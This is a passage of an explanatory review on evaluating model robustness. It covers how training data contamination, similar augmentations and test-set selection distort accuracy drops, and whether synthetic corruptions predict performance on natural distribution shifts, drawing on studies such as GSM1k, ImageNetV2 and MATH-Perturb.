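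They also repeated the ARC-Challenge grading with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and the results were nearly identical for most models. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose standard deviation across templates was 0.020 when it judged its own answers and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. The difference is small in absolute terms, but changing the judge alone changed the measured sensitivity by a factor of four.

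An evaluator can limit this problem by saving the responses to the original and altered questions, grading them all with both a fixed rule and a judge, and having people review the cases where the two grades differ. The reviewers should not know which version of the question a response came from. Whether a correct answer in the wrong format should count depends on how the answer will be used. A person will understand "the second option", but a program that expects the letter B may fail to process it.

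## When training has included the alterations or the test items

A drop in accuracy can mislead even after checks have ruled out chance, added difficulty and grading as causes, because both accuracies depend on the training data. A model trained on the same kind of alteration the test uses will have high transformed accuracy, even if it does poorly on other alterations. A model trained on the test items themselves will have inflated original accuracy, which makes the drop look larger even if the model is not fragile.

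### Training on one kind of noise

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch, each on photographs with one kind of distortion, and tested every network on all the distortions. The task was to sort photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bottle and truck, so guessing gives an accuracy of 6.25%. On the distortion it had trained on, each network easily beat people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second.

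That skill rarely transferred to other alterations. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. The two look much alike to people, but networks trained on one had close to chance accuracy on the other.

Training on a variety of distortions did not solve the problem. A network trained on every distortion except one of the two types of noise did well on the eight it had trained on, but got only 11% to 14% of pictures right when they contained the omitted noise. A network trained on that noise scored above 70% on such pictures. An evaluator who tested only the eight familiar distortions would have called the first network robust.

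### Gains that follow similarity

Developers who train on altered images usually leave out the exact corruptions in the test. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) shows that this precaution is not enough. Laying several shifted copies of an image over one another produces something like motion blur. Networks trained on these overlays did much better on motion-blurred images than a network trained on clean images, although none had trained on motion blur. Training on images with changed colours gave no such benefit.

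To measure similarity, Mintun and colleagues used the internal features that an image classifier computes. They described each alteration t by the average change it makes to those features:

f(t) = average over images x of [features(t(x)) − features(x)]

The distance between a training method and a test corruption is then the distance from the corruption's average f to the closest of 100,000 alterations sampled from the training method. It uses the closest alteration because networks can learn from rare examples. When two corruptions were mixed in training, error on one of them stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero.

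One study trained networks with 512 combinations of nine basic alterations and measured the distance between each combination and 15 test corruptions. For 12 of the corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks tended to make fewer errors on corruptions that resembled the alterations in their training.

Mintun and colleagues then built a second benchmark from the ten candidate corruptions least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the corruption strengths so that an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 had about the same error on both benchmarks. The table shows how much five training methods improved accuracy over that network, in percentage points.

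| Training method | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images, and AugMix blends several differently altered copies. The two score equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of its gain, while AugMix kept more than half. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix, which had a large lead over an ordinary ResNet-50, also kept a little over half of its gain.

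Of five other networks that did not rely mainly on altered training images, three did better on the new set and two did worse, by 0.1 and 1.1 points, so the new corruptions were not simply harder. The size of each gain still depends on the choice of corruptions. Without two of the ten, Patch Gaussian and AutoAugment would have been almost no better than ordinary training.

Mintun and colleagues suggest treating the alterations themselves as data. ImageNet-C has only 15 kinds of alteration, a tiny sample of everything that can happen to a photograph, so developers should tune their methods on one group of alterations and report results on a dissimilar group.

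### Training sets that already contain blur

That advice assumes developers know which alterations were in training. In 2019 most did, because ImageNet's photographs are mostly clean. Many newer image models learn from hundreds of millions of web images, including blurred, noisy and heavily compressed ones. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C therefore no longer tests such models on anything unfamiliar.

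Their replacement has six deliberately artificial distortions. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, one reduces it to bent vertical lines, and one shifts strips of it sideways. The other three cover it with geometric shapes, cover it with stickers cut from other images, or brighten and darken it in a checkerboard pattern. The benchmark applies each distortion at five strengths to 273 photographs in each of 16 broad categories, which gives about 131,000 images.

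Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C's images are less familiar than ImageNet-C's. They easily found examples resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions among LAION's web pictures. By a standard measure of distance between image sets, LAION is about 40 from ImageNet-C and about 70 from LAION-C. Models also scored much lower on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C.

The lower scores are weak evidence, because Li and colleagues set the top strength of each distortion so that either people or a standard model could only guess. A severe distortion can be hard without being unfamiliar, and it would probably also increase the measured distance. Removing the blurred and noisy pictures from a training set and retraining would give stronger evidence. Still, web pictures have plausibly raised scores on ImageNet-C, since a small share of similar images was enough in Mintun and colleagues' experiment.

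Li and colleagues also showed how much exposure to an alteration can affect a model. They took a large model already trained on LAION pictures and ImageNet, and trained it further on ImageNet photographs with the six distortions applied.

| | Clean photographs | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Shifted strips | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 99.8% | 45.2% | 51.2% | 69.8% | 88.2% | 64.4% | 24.6% |
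| After | 99.2% | 80.6% | 93.6% | 96.8% | 97.8% | 89.8% | 67.4% |

Average accuracy on the transformed images rose from 57% to 88%, while accuracy on clean photographs fell slightly, so the gap between them shrank from about 43 points to 12. Effective robustness would also have risen sharply, because accuracy on the original data, and therefore the transformed accuracy predicted from it, hardly changed. You can't tell from any of these scores that the model had been trained on the test distortions. Li and colleagues ran the experiment only to check that the distorted images were still recognisable, and they ask others not to train on the benchmark.

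Exposure during training does not account for all the progress, however. In 2018, people were more robust than networks to nearly every distortion that Geirhos and colleagues tried. When Li and colleagues later tested 58 models and 19 people, the best model did far better than the best person on stickers, shapes and the checkerboard, and about as well on the other three distortions. Unless the web pictures used for training include many photographs rebuilt as mosaics, the newer models have become better at recognising objects under distortions they did not train on.

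### How a memorised test produces a drop

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Suppose a model would score 70% on a test if all the items were new to it, but contamination raises its score on the originals to 90%. If it handles altered versions as well as it would handle new items, it scores 70% on them. Accuracy drops by 20 points, and conditional robustness is only 78%, even though the alteration did no harm.

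More generally, let a be the accuracy the model would have on new items and d the accuracy it really loses to the alteration. Let i₁ and i₂ be the points that contamination adds to its original and transformed accuracy. Then

accuracy drop = (a + i₁) − (a − d + i₂) = d + i₁ − i₂

The drop equals the real loss d only if contamination adds the same amount to both scores, or nothing to either.

Contamination can only add points on items the model would otherwise get wrong. If a model's accuracy without contamination would be a, and it has memorised the answers to a share s of the items, easy and hard alike, its accuracy is inflated by s(1 − a). A model that would otherwise score 70% gains 20 points from memorising two thirds of the items, because it now gets two thirds of the 30% it would have missed right. A model that would otherwise score 97% can gain at most three points, even if it has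 memorised the whole test. A small drop in a strong model's accuracy on the transformed test set is therefore poor evidence that its training data were clean.

### Rewording the questions

*Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations* (Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) introduces C-BOD, a method for detecting models that are overfitted to a benchmark, meaning too dependent on its phrasing. A language model rewords every question in the benchmark but leaves the answer options unchanged. C-BOD then flags the model being tested as overfitted if McNemar's test shows that it does significantly better on the original wording.

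On MMLU reworded by Claude 3.5 Haiku, C-BOD flagged 22 of 27 open-weight models and all five OpenAI models. GPT-4o fell from 83.9% to 81.5%, and GPT-5-mini from 90.6% to 88.4%. The open-weight models lost an average of 2.15% of their original scores. (The abstract's figure of 2.75% covers only the models with significant drops.)

McNemar's test shows that most of these drops are not due to chance, but that is not enough to show overfitting. With about 14,000 questions, the test can detect a drop of about one percentage point from any cause, including rewordings that are harder or wrong. Cohen-Inger and colleagues used a language model to check every rewording and corrected the 1% to 2% that failed, but some errors seem to remain. In one example that they present as overfitting, the original question divides seven by the reciprocal of an integer, while the reworded version divides seven by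 the integer itself. Neither version has a solution as printed.

Cohen-Inger and colleagues' results on GPQA are also hard to explain by overfitting. They chose this newer benchmark partly because its questions were less likely to be in training data, and they doubt that overfitting affects it much yet. But Gemma 2B's accuracy, which fell by less than one point on reworded MMLU questions, fell by five points on reworded GPQA questions, from 34.3% to 29.1%. A different language model reworded the GPQA questions, which may explain part of the difference, but a drop of that size on a less exposed test suggests that rewording alone can lower accuracy.

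Not every benchmark shows a drop. *MathConstruct* (2025) found nearly equal scores on original and reworded versions of its olympiad problems, which its developers had already modified to limit contamination. Of the 12 models tested, only OpenAI's o1-mini scored significantly lower on the reworded versions, by 4.0 points with a margin of error of 3.6, and that drop was no longer significant after a correction for the number of models tested.

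Counting lost and gained correct answers separately makes a drop in accuracy easier to interpret. Memorising the original wording can make a model lose correct answers when the wording changes, but it can't explain why a model gets a reworded question right after failing the original. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found many cases of both, and concludes that some apparent signs of contamination are really sensitivity to phrasing. In the worked example, the 70% model loses 20 correct answers per hundred and gains none. A model that loses 30 and gains 10 has the same drop, but memorisation can't explain all of its changed answers. C-BOD's published tables give only the difference between losses and gains.

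### Writing new problems

An evaluator can also have people write new items to the same specification instead of altering old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024) did this for GSM8K, the school maths benchmark on which GSM-Symbolic is based. Their GSM1k has 1,205 problems, written without language models and initially kept private so that they could not enter training data.

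New problems have no originals to pair with, so a fair comparison requires the two sets to be equally difficult. To create GSM1k, writers looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones with a set number of solution steps. Zhang and colleagues then discarded problems until the sizes of the answers also matched those in GSM8K. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. This timed test had 14 participants, too few to rule out a difference of a few points, but two language models built before GSM8K existed also did about equally well on both sets.

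Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems in GSM1k. Nearly every size and version of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models did worse on them, while the strongest models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no gap. Even models with large gaps could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, scored 6 points lower but still got more than half of them right.

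To see whether memorisation explained the gaps, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test problems, since models tend to assign higher probability to text they were trained on. The rank correlation between this probability and the gap was positive but modest, at 0.36. One maths model had one of the largest gaps but assigned the problems a fairly low probability. The Llemma models, whose training data are public and contain a few GSM8K problems, assigned them a high probability but had almost no gap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers collected training data similar to GSM8K, or chose among versions of a model by their GSM8K scores. Either practice raises the score even if the test problems aren't in the training data.

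Later work has found gaps in newer models but has not established their cause. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of the SDAR-Chat models drops by 2% to 7% from GSM8K to GSM1k, with the 4-billion-parameter version falling from 86.1% to 82.6%. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) changed the numbers in GSM8K problems and counted only logical errors, not arithmetic ones. Gemma 2 2B made logical errors on 6% more of the altered problems than of the originals, and GPT-4o on about 1% more, while Llama 3.2 3B made fewer.

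*Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a gap between GSM8K and GSM1k scores could come from memorisation, imperfect matching or reliance on GSM8K's style, and that scores alone cannot distinguish these causes. It proposes first checking whether a simple classifier can use surface features to tell the two sets apart. If one can, every comparison between the sets is open to doubt.

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested for memorisation using CoDeC, which measures a model's confidence instead of its accuracy. CoDeC checks whether a model becomes less confident about a benchmark item after seeing others from the same benchmark, as tends to happen with memorised text. Across four small models, this happened for 21% to 78% of GSM8K items, but never for a version of GSM8K with redefined arithmetic operators. The paper concludes that the models had memorised GSM8K's text. However, the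 comparison doesn't isolate memorisation, because examples are bound to help a model with operators whose meaning has just changed. Newer models may also have trained on GSM1k, which Zhang and colleagues promised to publish by June 2025 at the latest.

### Keeping or defeating the old method

A model might also memorise how to solve a problem instead of its answer. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *MATH-Perturb*, using 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Twelve mathematically trained PhD students wrote two slightly edited versions of each problem, a simple one that the original method still solves and a hard one that it doesn't.

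One original problem is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from ten around a table sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people give presentations in order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must then sit in the middle, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes accounted only for the three seats being consecutive and answered 1/12.

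All 18 models did worse on the hard versions. The accuracy of o1-mini was 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% on the simple versions and 78.5% on the hard ones. The hard problems were designed to need more advanced mathematics, so the 16-point fall does not measure memorisation. Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed eight (40%) to methods or assumptions carried over from the original problem. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to three fifths.

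The simple versions give a better test, because 164 of the problems came from MATH's public training set, which any developer may train on, and 115 came from its test set, which nobody should train on. If a drop in accuracy comes from fragility alone, it should be about the same for both groups. The last column of the table subtracts the drop on test problems from the drop on training problems.

| Model | Training problems: original | Simple version | Test problems: original | Simple version | Difference in drops |
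|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3% | 7.3% | 5.2% | 7.8% | 27.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 26.1% | 11.5 points |
| GPT-4o | 68.9% | 61.0% | 64.4% | 63.5% | 7.1 points |
| o1-mini | 93.9% | 93.3% | 94.8% | 97.4% | 3.2 points |
| GPT-4-turbo | 55.5% | 56.7% | 59.1% | 53.0% | −7.3 points |

MetaMath-13B solved 53 of the 164 training problems but only 12 of their simple versions. On test problems, it solved 6 originals and 9 simple versions. Its large drop comes almost entirely from exposure to the training problems. The evidence is weaker for the other models. Training on a problem should not make its original version harder, so GPT-4-turbo's −7.3 is probably due to chance, and GPT-4o's 7.1 could be too.

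### When the drop disappears but contamination remains

All these tests assume that contamination raises the original score more than the altered one. This assumption fails if the training data contain reworded copies of the test questions. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model reword the test questions of several benchmarks until the usual check for contamination, a search for matching strings of text, no longer found them. They then trained small models on the reworded questions and tested those models on the originals.

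Llama 2 13B's accuracy rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. Training on a Chinese translation of MMLU was enough to raise its MMLU accuracy to 80.9%. Yang and colleagues do not report scores on further rewordings, but a model that has learned the answers from one wording and can give them in another would very likely do well on a third. Both original and transformed accuracy would then be far too high, and the drop between them could be close to zero because i₁ and i₂ cancel in the formula.

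Training data can include test items by accident. Yang and colleagues found reworded copies of 12.8% of HumanEval's programming tasks in CodeAlpaca, a training set that a language model generated.

Rewording a test also does not reliably correct the scores of a contaminated model. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) compared contaminated models with clean ones question by question. Under mild contamination, the agreement between their results on the ARC science questions was 0.923 with no alteration and 0.921 with reworded answer options. Alterations that changed the meaning generally did more to reduce the effect of contamination, but they also changed what the test measured. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) adds that a contaminated model can match a clean one's overall score on an altered test even if the test has not recovered the model's true ability, because scores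 that are too low on some questions can offset scores that are too high on others.

Contamination can also inflate scores on new questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained models on items equivalent in content to a benchmark's test items but worded differently. Scores also rose on other items from the same benchmark that had no equivalent in the training data, but not on related benchmarks. Training on items that only covered a similar topic had no such effect. If training on GSM8K equivalents can raise GSM1k scores in the same way, the gap between the two scores may be small despite a good deal of contamination.

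### Comparisons that separate fragility from memorisation

The most informative design alters new items as well as old ones. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% and rewording lowers it by 5 points. The table shows what an evaluator would observe under four assumptions about the model's training. The inflation figures are invented, and the last column is for a different benchmark of the same skill, assumed to be equally difficult.

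| Training data | Old items | Old items, reworded | New items | New items, reworded | Different benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test items | 70% | 65% | 70% | 65% | 70% |
| Original items only | 90% | 65% | 70% | 65% | 70% |
| Original and reworded items | 90% | 85% | 70% | 65% | 70% |
| Many equivalents, with gains on new items too | 90% | 85% | 80% | 75% | 70% |

The drop on new items is 5 points in every row, so it measures fragility whatever the training data contained. On old items, the drop is 25 points if the model has memorised only the original wording, and 5 in the other three cases. An evaluator who looked only at old items would therefore detect one kind of contamination and miss two. Comparing old items with new ones reveals the third case but shows only 10 of the 20 points in the fourth, and only the different benchmark shows all 20.

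*ConStat* (2024) uses three of these comparisons, testing a model on reworded items, on new items of the same kind and on another benchmark for the same task, such as MathQA for GSM8K. Benchmarks are rarely equally difficult, so it compares the model's results with those of reference models, much as effective robustness does. A model is suspect only if it does worse on the comparison test than reference models with similar scores on the original benchmark. If the reference models are contaminated to the same degree, the method does not detect the contamination.

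When the training data are public, an evaluator can search them for the test items, as Spiesberger and colleagues did with Olmo 3. A search for identical text misses reworded copies.

The 5-point drop on new items still applies only to rewording. If the developer trained the model on many paraphrases, its accuracy may hold up unusually well under paraphrase but no better than other models' when questions contain typing errors. An evaluator can check this by adding alterations unlike any the developer is known to have used, as with Mintun and colleagues' image corruptions.

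## Whether transformed items predict performance on unseen data

People who look up a robustness score usually care about inputs that nobody has tested yet, such as next month's photographs or the questions customers will type. A high transformed accuracy seems relevant because it shows the model coping with something other than the original test. The reasoning has three premises:

1. The altered items are new to the model.
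2. The alterations resemble the variation the model will meet in use.
3. Models that cope with these alterations also tend to cope with other changes.

Therefore, a high transformed accuracy indicates good performance on unseen data.

Altered items are not new to a model if its training data included the test items, reworded copies of them or the same kinds of alteration. Otherwise, only their wording or form is new, since a misspelt question requires the same fact as the original. To test the other premises, researchers have to compare altered items with unaltered data.

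### What an altered test set lacks

Transforming a test set can't add topics, objects or kinds of question that it lacks. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise 20 types of business from Google StreetView pictures of storefronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 72.8% of new pictures from the same countries correctly. Accuracy fell by at most 1.4 points on pictures from earlier years or an older camera, but it was only 43.3% on pictures from France, where buildings and shop fronts look different in ways that blurring the original pictures would not reproduce.

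Wrong labels also carry over to the transformed items. Suppose 5% of a test's labels are wrong and each transformed item keeps its original label. A model that answers every item correctly then scores 95% on both versions, and its accuracy drop of zero doesn't reveal the wrong labels. A model that has learned the labellers' mistakes from its training data could score higher than 95% on both.

The transformed test set also reflects the choices of whoever selected the original items. Work on ImageNet has shown that those choices can have a large effect.

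### A second ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set meant to be as similar as possible to the original. They searched Flickr, the photo site that the original process had used, for pictures uploaded in a similar period. Paid online workers saw grids of 48 candidates and selected those that showed a given object. At least ten workers judged each picture, and its selection frequency is the share who selected it. The grids also contained original ImageNet pictures, so the researchers could choose new ones with a similar spread of selection frequencies. The resulting test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 photographs, ten for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

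All the models did worse on the new ImageNet test set than on the original, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the model with the best original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The ranking of the models barely changed. With 10,000 photographs, chance accounts for about one point of the drop. If years of tuning against the original test set had caused the rest, the newest models should have lost the most, but more accurate models lost slightly less. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably a little harder to classify.

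They also offer a simple model of how harder photographs could produce such a regular pattern. Suppose the difficulty of photographs follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a classifier with skill s gets a photograph of difficulty t right with probability Φ(s − t). Averaging over all photographs gives

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

If the new photographs are harder on average but equally varied in difficulty, μ rises and σ stays the same. Every classifier's accuracy then falls by the same amount on the probit scale. The observed drops were nearly equal, 0.31 for AlexNet and 0.36 for the best model.

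Recht and colleagues made two more versions from the same pool of Flickr pictures, using different rules for choosing them.

| Rule for choosing photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match ImageNet's selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

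The researchers checked the labels in all three versions by hand, yet changing the rule for selecting photographs moved average accuracy by about 14 points. This is roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and others with similar accuracy. Foggy, noisy and blurred copies of ImageNet all use the same selection of photographs, so testing a model on them can't show how it would have done on a different selection.

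The matched version is also an imperfect copy. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later analysis that found statistical biases in how it was built and estimated that correcting for them would reduce the drop to 3.6 points.

### Robustness to alterations and robustness to new photographs

Taori and colleagues used ImageNetV2 and six other natural test sets to check whether models that stay accurate on altered images also stay accurate on new data. They ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, which included 38 kinds of image corruption, most at several strengths, and four attacks. The models included 78 ordinary ones, 86 that used a method meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on much more data.

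Effective robustness is a model's accuracy beyond what its original accuracy predicts. They calculated it for each model on the altered images and on ImageNetV2, then correlated the two figures across all models except the ordinary ones, which define the prediction. The correlation was −0.05 for attacks and 0.24 for corruptions, so effective robustness to corruptions accounts for about 6% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

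For example, the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had a 17-point lead over an ordinary ResNet-50 on corrupted images. That lead barely carried over to ImageNetV2, where its effective robustness was −0.1 points, compared with −0.8 for the ordinary network.

The correlation is low partly because there was little variation to predict. Few models were more than a point or two from the line on ImageNetV2, and sampling error on 10,000 photographs is nearly a point. Noise of that size could hide a weak relationship but not a strong one, because if even a third of the 17 points had carried over, the network would have been far above the line.

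The results varied with the natural test set and the alteration. The table gives correlations of effective robustness from a separate calculation in the same paper, so its ImageNetV2 figures differ by 0.01 from those above. The video tests measure accuracy on either single frames or runs of similar frames, and a run counts as correct only if the model gets every frame right.

| Natural test set | All corruptions | All attacks | Best single alteration |
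|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 | Brightness, 0.56 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 | Brightness, 0.48 |
| Single frames, first video collection | 0.60 | 0.30 | Gaussian blur, 0.67 |
| Single frames, second video collection | 0.50 | 0.35 | Gaussian blur, 0.57 |
| Runs of frames, first video collection | 0.65 | 0.84 | A weak attack, 0.84 |
| Runs of frames, second video collection | 0.52 | 0.70 | A weak attack, 0.70 |
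| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 | Brightness, 0.16 |

The last column makes the alterations look more predictive than they are, since each entry is the highest of more than 40 correlations. The correlations also depend on how the altered images were stored. The 0.56 for brightness comes from images saved as JPEG files. When the researchers brightened images in memory instead, the correlation was 0.34, and on ObjectNet it fell from 0.48 to 0.11.

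Robustness to some alterations was negatively correlated with performance on unseen data. For example, models that were unusually robust to fog tended to do unusually poorly on runs of video frames, with a correlation of −0.64 on the first collection.

Even a good predictor of robustness may be useless as a training target. A ResNet-50 trained on images with altered brightness had an effective robustness of −0.3 on ImageNetV2, about the same as the ordinary network it was based on. If developers started training on such images because accuracy on them predicts natural robustness, that accuracy would probably stop being a good predictor.

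Original accuracy was a much better guide. Among the ordinary models, it accounted for practically all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2, 95% of the variation on ObjectNet and on single frames from the first video collection, and 83% on the second. Someone choosing between ordinary classifiers for photographs like these would therefore learn little more by testing them on corrupted images. Miller and colleagues found shifts where original accuracy is a poor guide too, such as tissue images from a new hospital, but that does not make corruption scores a good guide there.

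Training on more varied data was the only change that helped on several natural test sets. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 image classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points on ImageNetV2, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures reached 1.5. Quantity alone was not enough, since a ResNet-101 trained on Google's 300 million photographs scored −0.2. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on fewer classes or on as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet's pictures, accuracy changed but effective robustness did not. The gains from outside data are also open to Shi and colleagues' objection that a line based only on ImageNet accuracy can favour models trained on something else.

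### Where gains carried over to real images

Hendrycks and colleagues were more optimistic about synthetic tests, because they used different natural test sets. They collected 1,000 Flickr photographs by searching for object names plus the word "blurry". Every method that improved accuracy on ImageNet-C also improved it on these photographs. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix, neither of which uses the corruptions in ImageNet-C, did best.

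The same combination helped on ImageNet-R, the collection of paintings, toys and other renditions. The network using it classified 46.8% of them correctly, compared with 36.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The two networks were almost equally accurate on photographs of the same 200 classes (92.0% and 92.1%), so the gain can't come from better recognition in general. Taori and colleagues later added these networks to the set they were studying and agreed, measuring the combined method's effective robustness on ImageNet-R at 10.2 points.

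The table shows how each method did separately, including on storefronts.

| Test images | Ordinary ResNet-50 | With AugMix | With DeepAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, 200 classes | 92.1% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Renditions of the same classes | 36.1% | 41.1% | 42.2% |
| Storefronts, same countries as in training | 72.8% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| Storefronts, France | 43.3% | 44.6% | 40.9% |

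Both methods raised scores on renditions by at least five points, but neither helped much on French storefronts, where DeepAugment lowered scores. On photographs of clothing that differed from the training pictures in size, viewpoint or how much of the garment was hidden, scores rose by only a point or two, about as much as they did under the training conditions.

Hendrycks and colleagues explain the pattern by image networks' heavy reliance on surface texture. Blur, noise and paint all change texture, so a network that relies on it less is more accurate on all three. A French shop front, by contrast, has ordinary textures in an unfamiliar arrangement. This would also explain much of the apparent conflict with Taori and colleagues, since ImageNetV2 consists of ordinary photographs, on which relying less on texture has no particular advantage.

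Adversarial training also gave networks effective robustness to an even narrower kind of natural change, the differences between neighbouring video frames. This training makes a network's answers stable under tiny changes to the pixels, and neighbouring frames differ by little more than that. The trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on runs of frames from one video collection and 4.9 on the other. However, the adversarially trained ResNet-50s got fewer runs right on average than an ordinary ResNet-50.

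Training on JPEG-compressed images helped more clearly, raising a ResNet-50's accuracy on single frames from the second video collection by 6.3 points. This may be because compressed images look like compressed video, but Taori and colleagues do not establish the cause. On ImageNetV2, the same network's effective robustness was −0.2.

### Artificial and real weather

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. All had been trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs taken in ordinary weather. To compare artificial corruptions with real conditions, the researchers scored each network on Cityscapes images with 15 artificial corruptions at medium strength, and on photographs of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and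 snow.

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so evaluators can't assume that a transformation represents the condition it is named after.

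Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall figure that artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute for collecting real images. That goes too far, because they correlated raw scores, and a better network tends to do better in every kind of weather. Let r(a,b) be the correlation between artificial and real bad weather, and let r(a,c) and r(b,c) be their correlations with performance on clean images. The correlation that remains after allowing for clean performance is

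[r(a,b) − r(a,c) · r(b,c)] / √[(1 − r(a,c)²)(1 − r(b,c)²)]

Suppose accuracy on clean images had a correlation of 0.8 with both accuracy on artificial corruptions and accuracy in bad weather. After controlling for clean accuracy, the correlation between the other two would be 0.33. If both hypothetical correlations were 0.9 instead, it would be −0.27. The raw correlation of 0.76 therefore shows that artificial corruptions can identify better networks, but clean images might do so equally well. It doesn't show that the corruptions measure anything more about how a network handles bad weather.

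### Real edits to text

For text, *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) used edits that people had already made to Wikipedia, the source of the passages in SQuAD and many other reading tests. Wu and colleagues replaced passages with later versions from Wikipedia's public edit history and kept only the questions whose reference answers still appeared in the text.

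Sixteen older models trained on SQuAD lost at most 1.5% of their F1 score. Thirteen newer generative models lost more on seven other reading tests, with average losses ranging from 3.9% on BoolQ to 22.2% on DROP, whose questions require counting and arithmetic.

The figure for DROP may overstate how fragile models are. If an editor removes one of four touchdowns from a match report, the answer to "how many touchdowns?" becomes three. But if the number four still appears elsewhere in the text, the question stays in the test with four marked as the correct answer. Wu and colleagues checked the validity of 210 edited SQuAD 2.0 passages on which at least one older model had gone from a right answer to a wrong one. People could still find the correct answer in 86% of them.

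Real edits caused models to fail mostly when they changed the sentence containing the answer. That sentence was unchanged in only 34.5% of cases where a model went from a right answer to a wrong one, compared with 71.5% of cases where the models stayed right. The size of the edit had almost no relation to failure. A script that spreads typing errors evenly through a passage is therefore a poor imitation of the edits that cause most failures.

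Synthetic changes were still useful for training. Wu and colleagues retrained older models on passages with 13 kinds of synthetic change, which generally improved the models' results on real edits, sometimes by more than training on real edits did. They note that earlier research on machine translation found no such benefit. The training benefit also does not establish that models that score well on synthetic changes will score well on real ones, a question Wu and colleagues leave to future work.

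### Real users' wording

Real users' questions often look very different from benchmark questions. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compares 1,000 queries from the logs of a working system that answers questions by searching documents with three sets of 1,000 queries written by language models. Only 21.0% of the real queries were well-formed sentences, and 8.8% were single words. Their median length was 5.5 words, compared with 14 for the synthetic conversational questions. A synthetic set of keyword queries had nearly the same average length as the real queries (6.5 words and 7.0), but almost none of them were single words.

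*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026), which tests search systems built on language models, points out that changing one word matters more in a short query than in a long, repetitive one. Paraphrasing lowered search quality by only about 3% on HotpotQA, and the paper suggests that this is partly because the questions are long, averaging 17.6 words, compared with 6.0 for queries in MS MARCO, another search benchmark. A model that copes with typing errors in long exam questions may therefore do worse on three-word queries with the same kind of error.

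Synthetic errors can be made more realistic. *PersonalQuery-Benchmark* (2026) generates errors that follow each user's own past mistakes and compares them with errors from random characters and from other users. The comparison tests how well the errors match the user, but not whether a model's score on random errors predicts its score on real ones.

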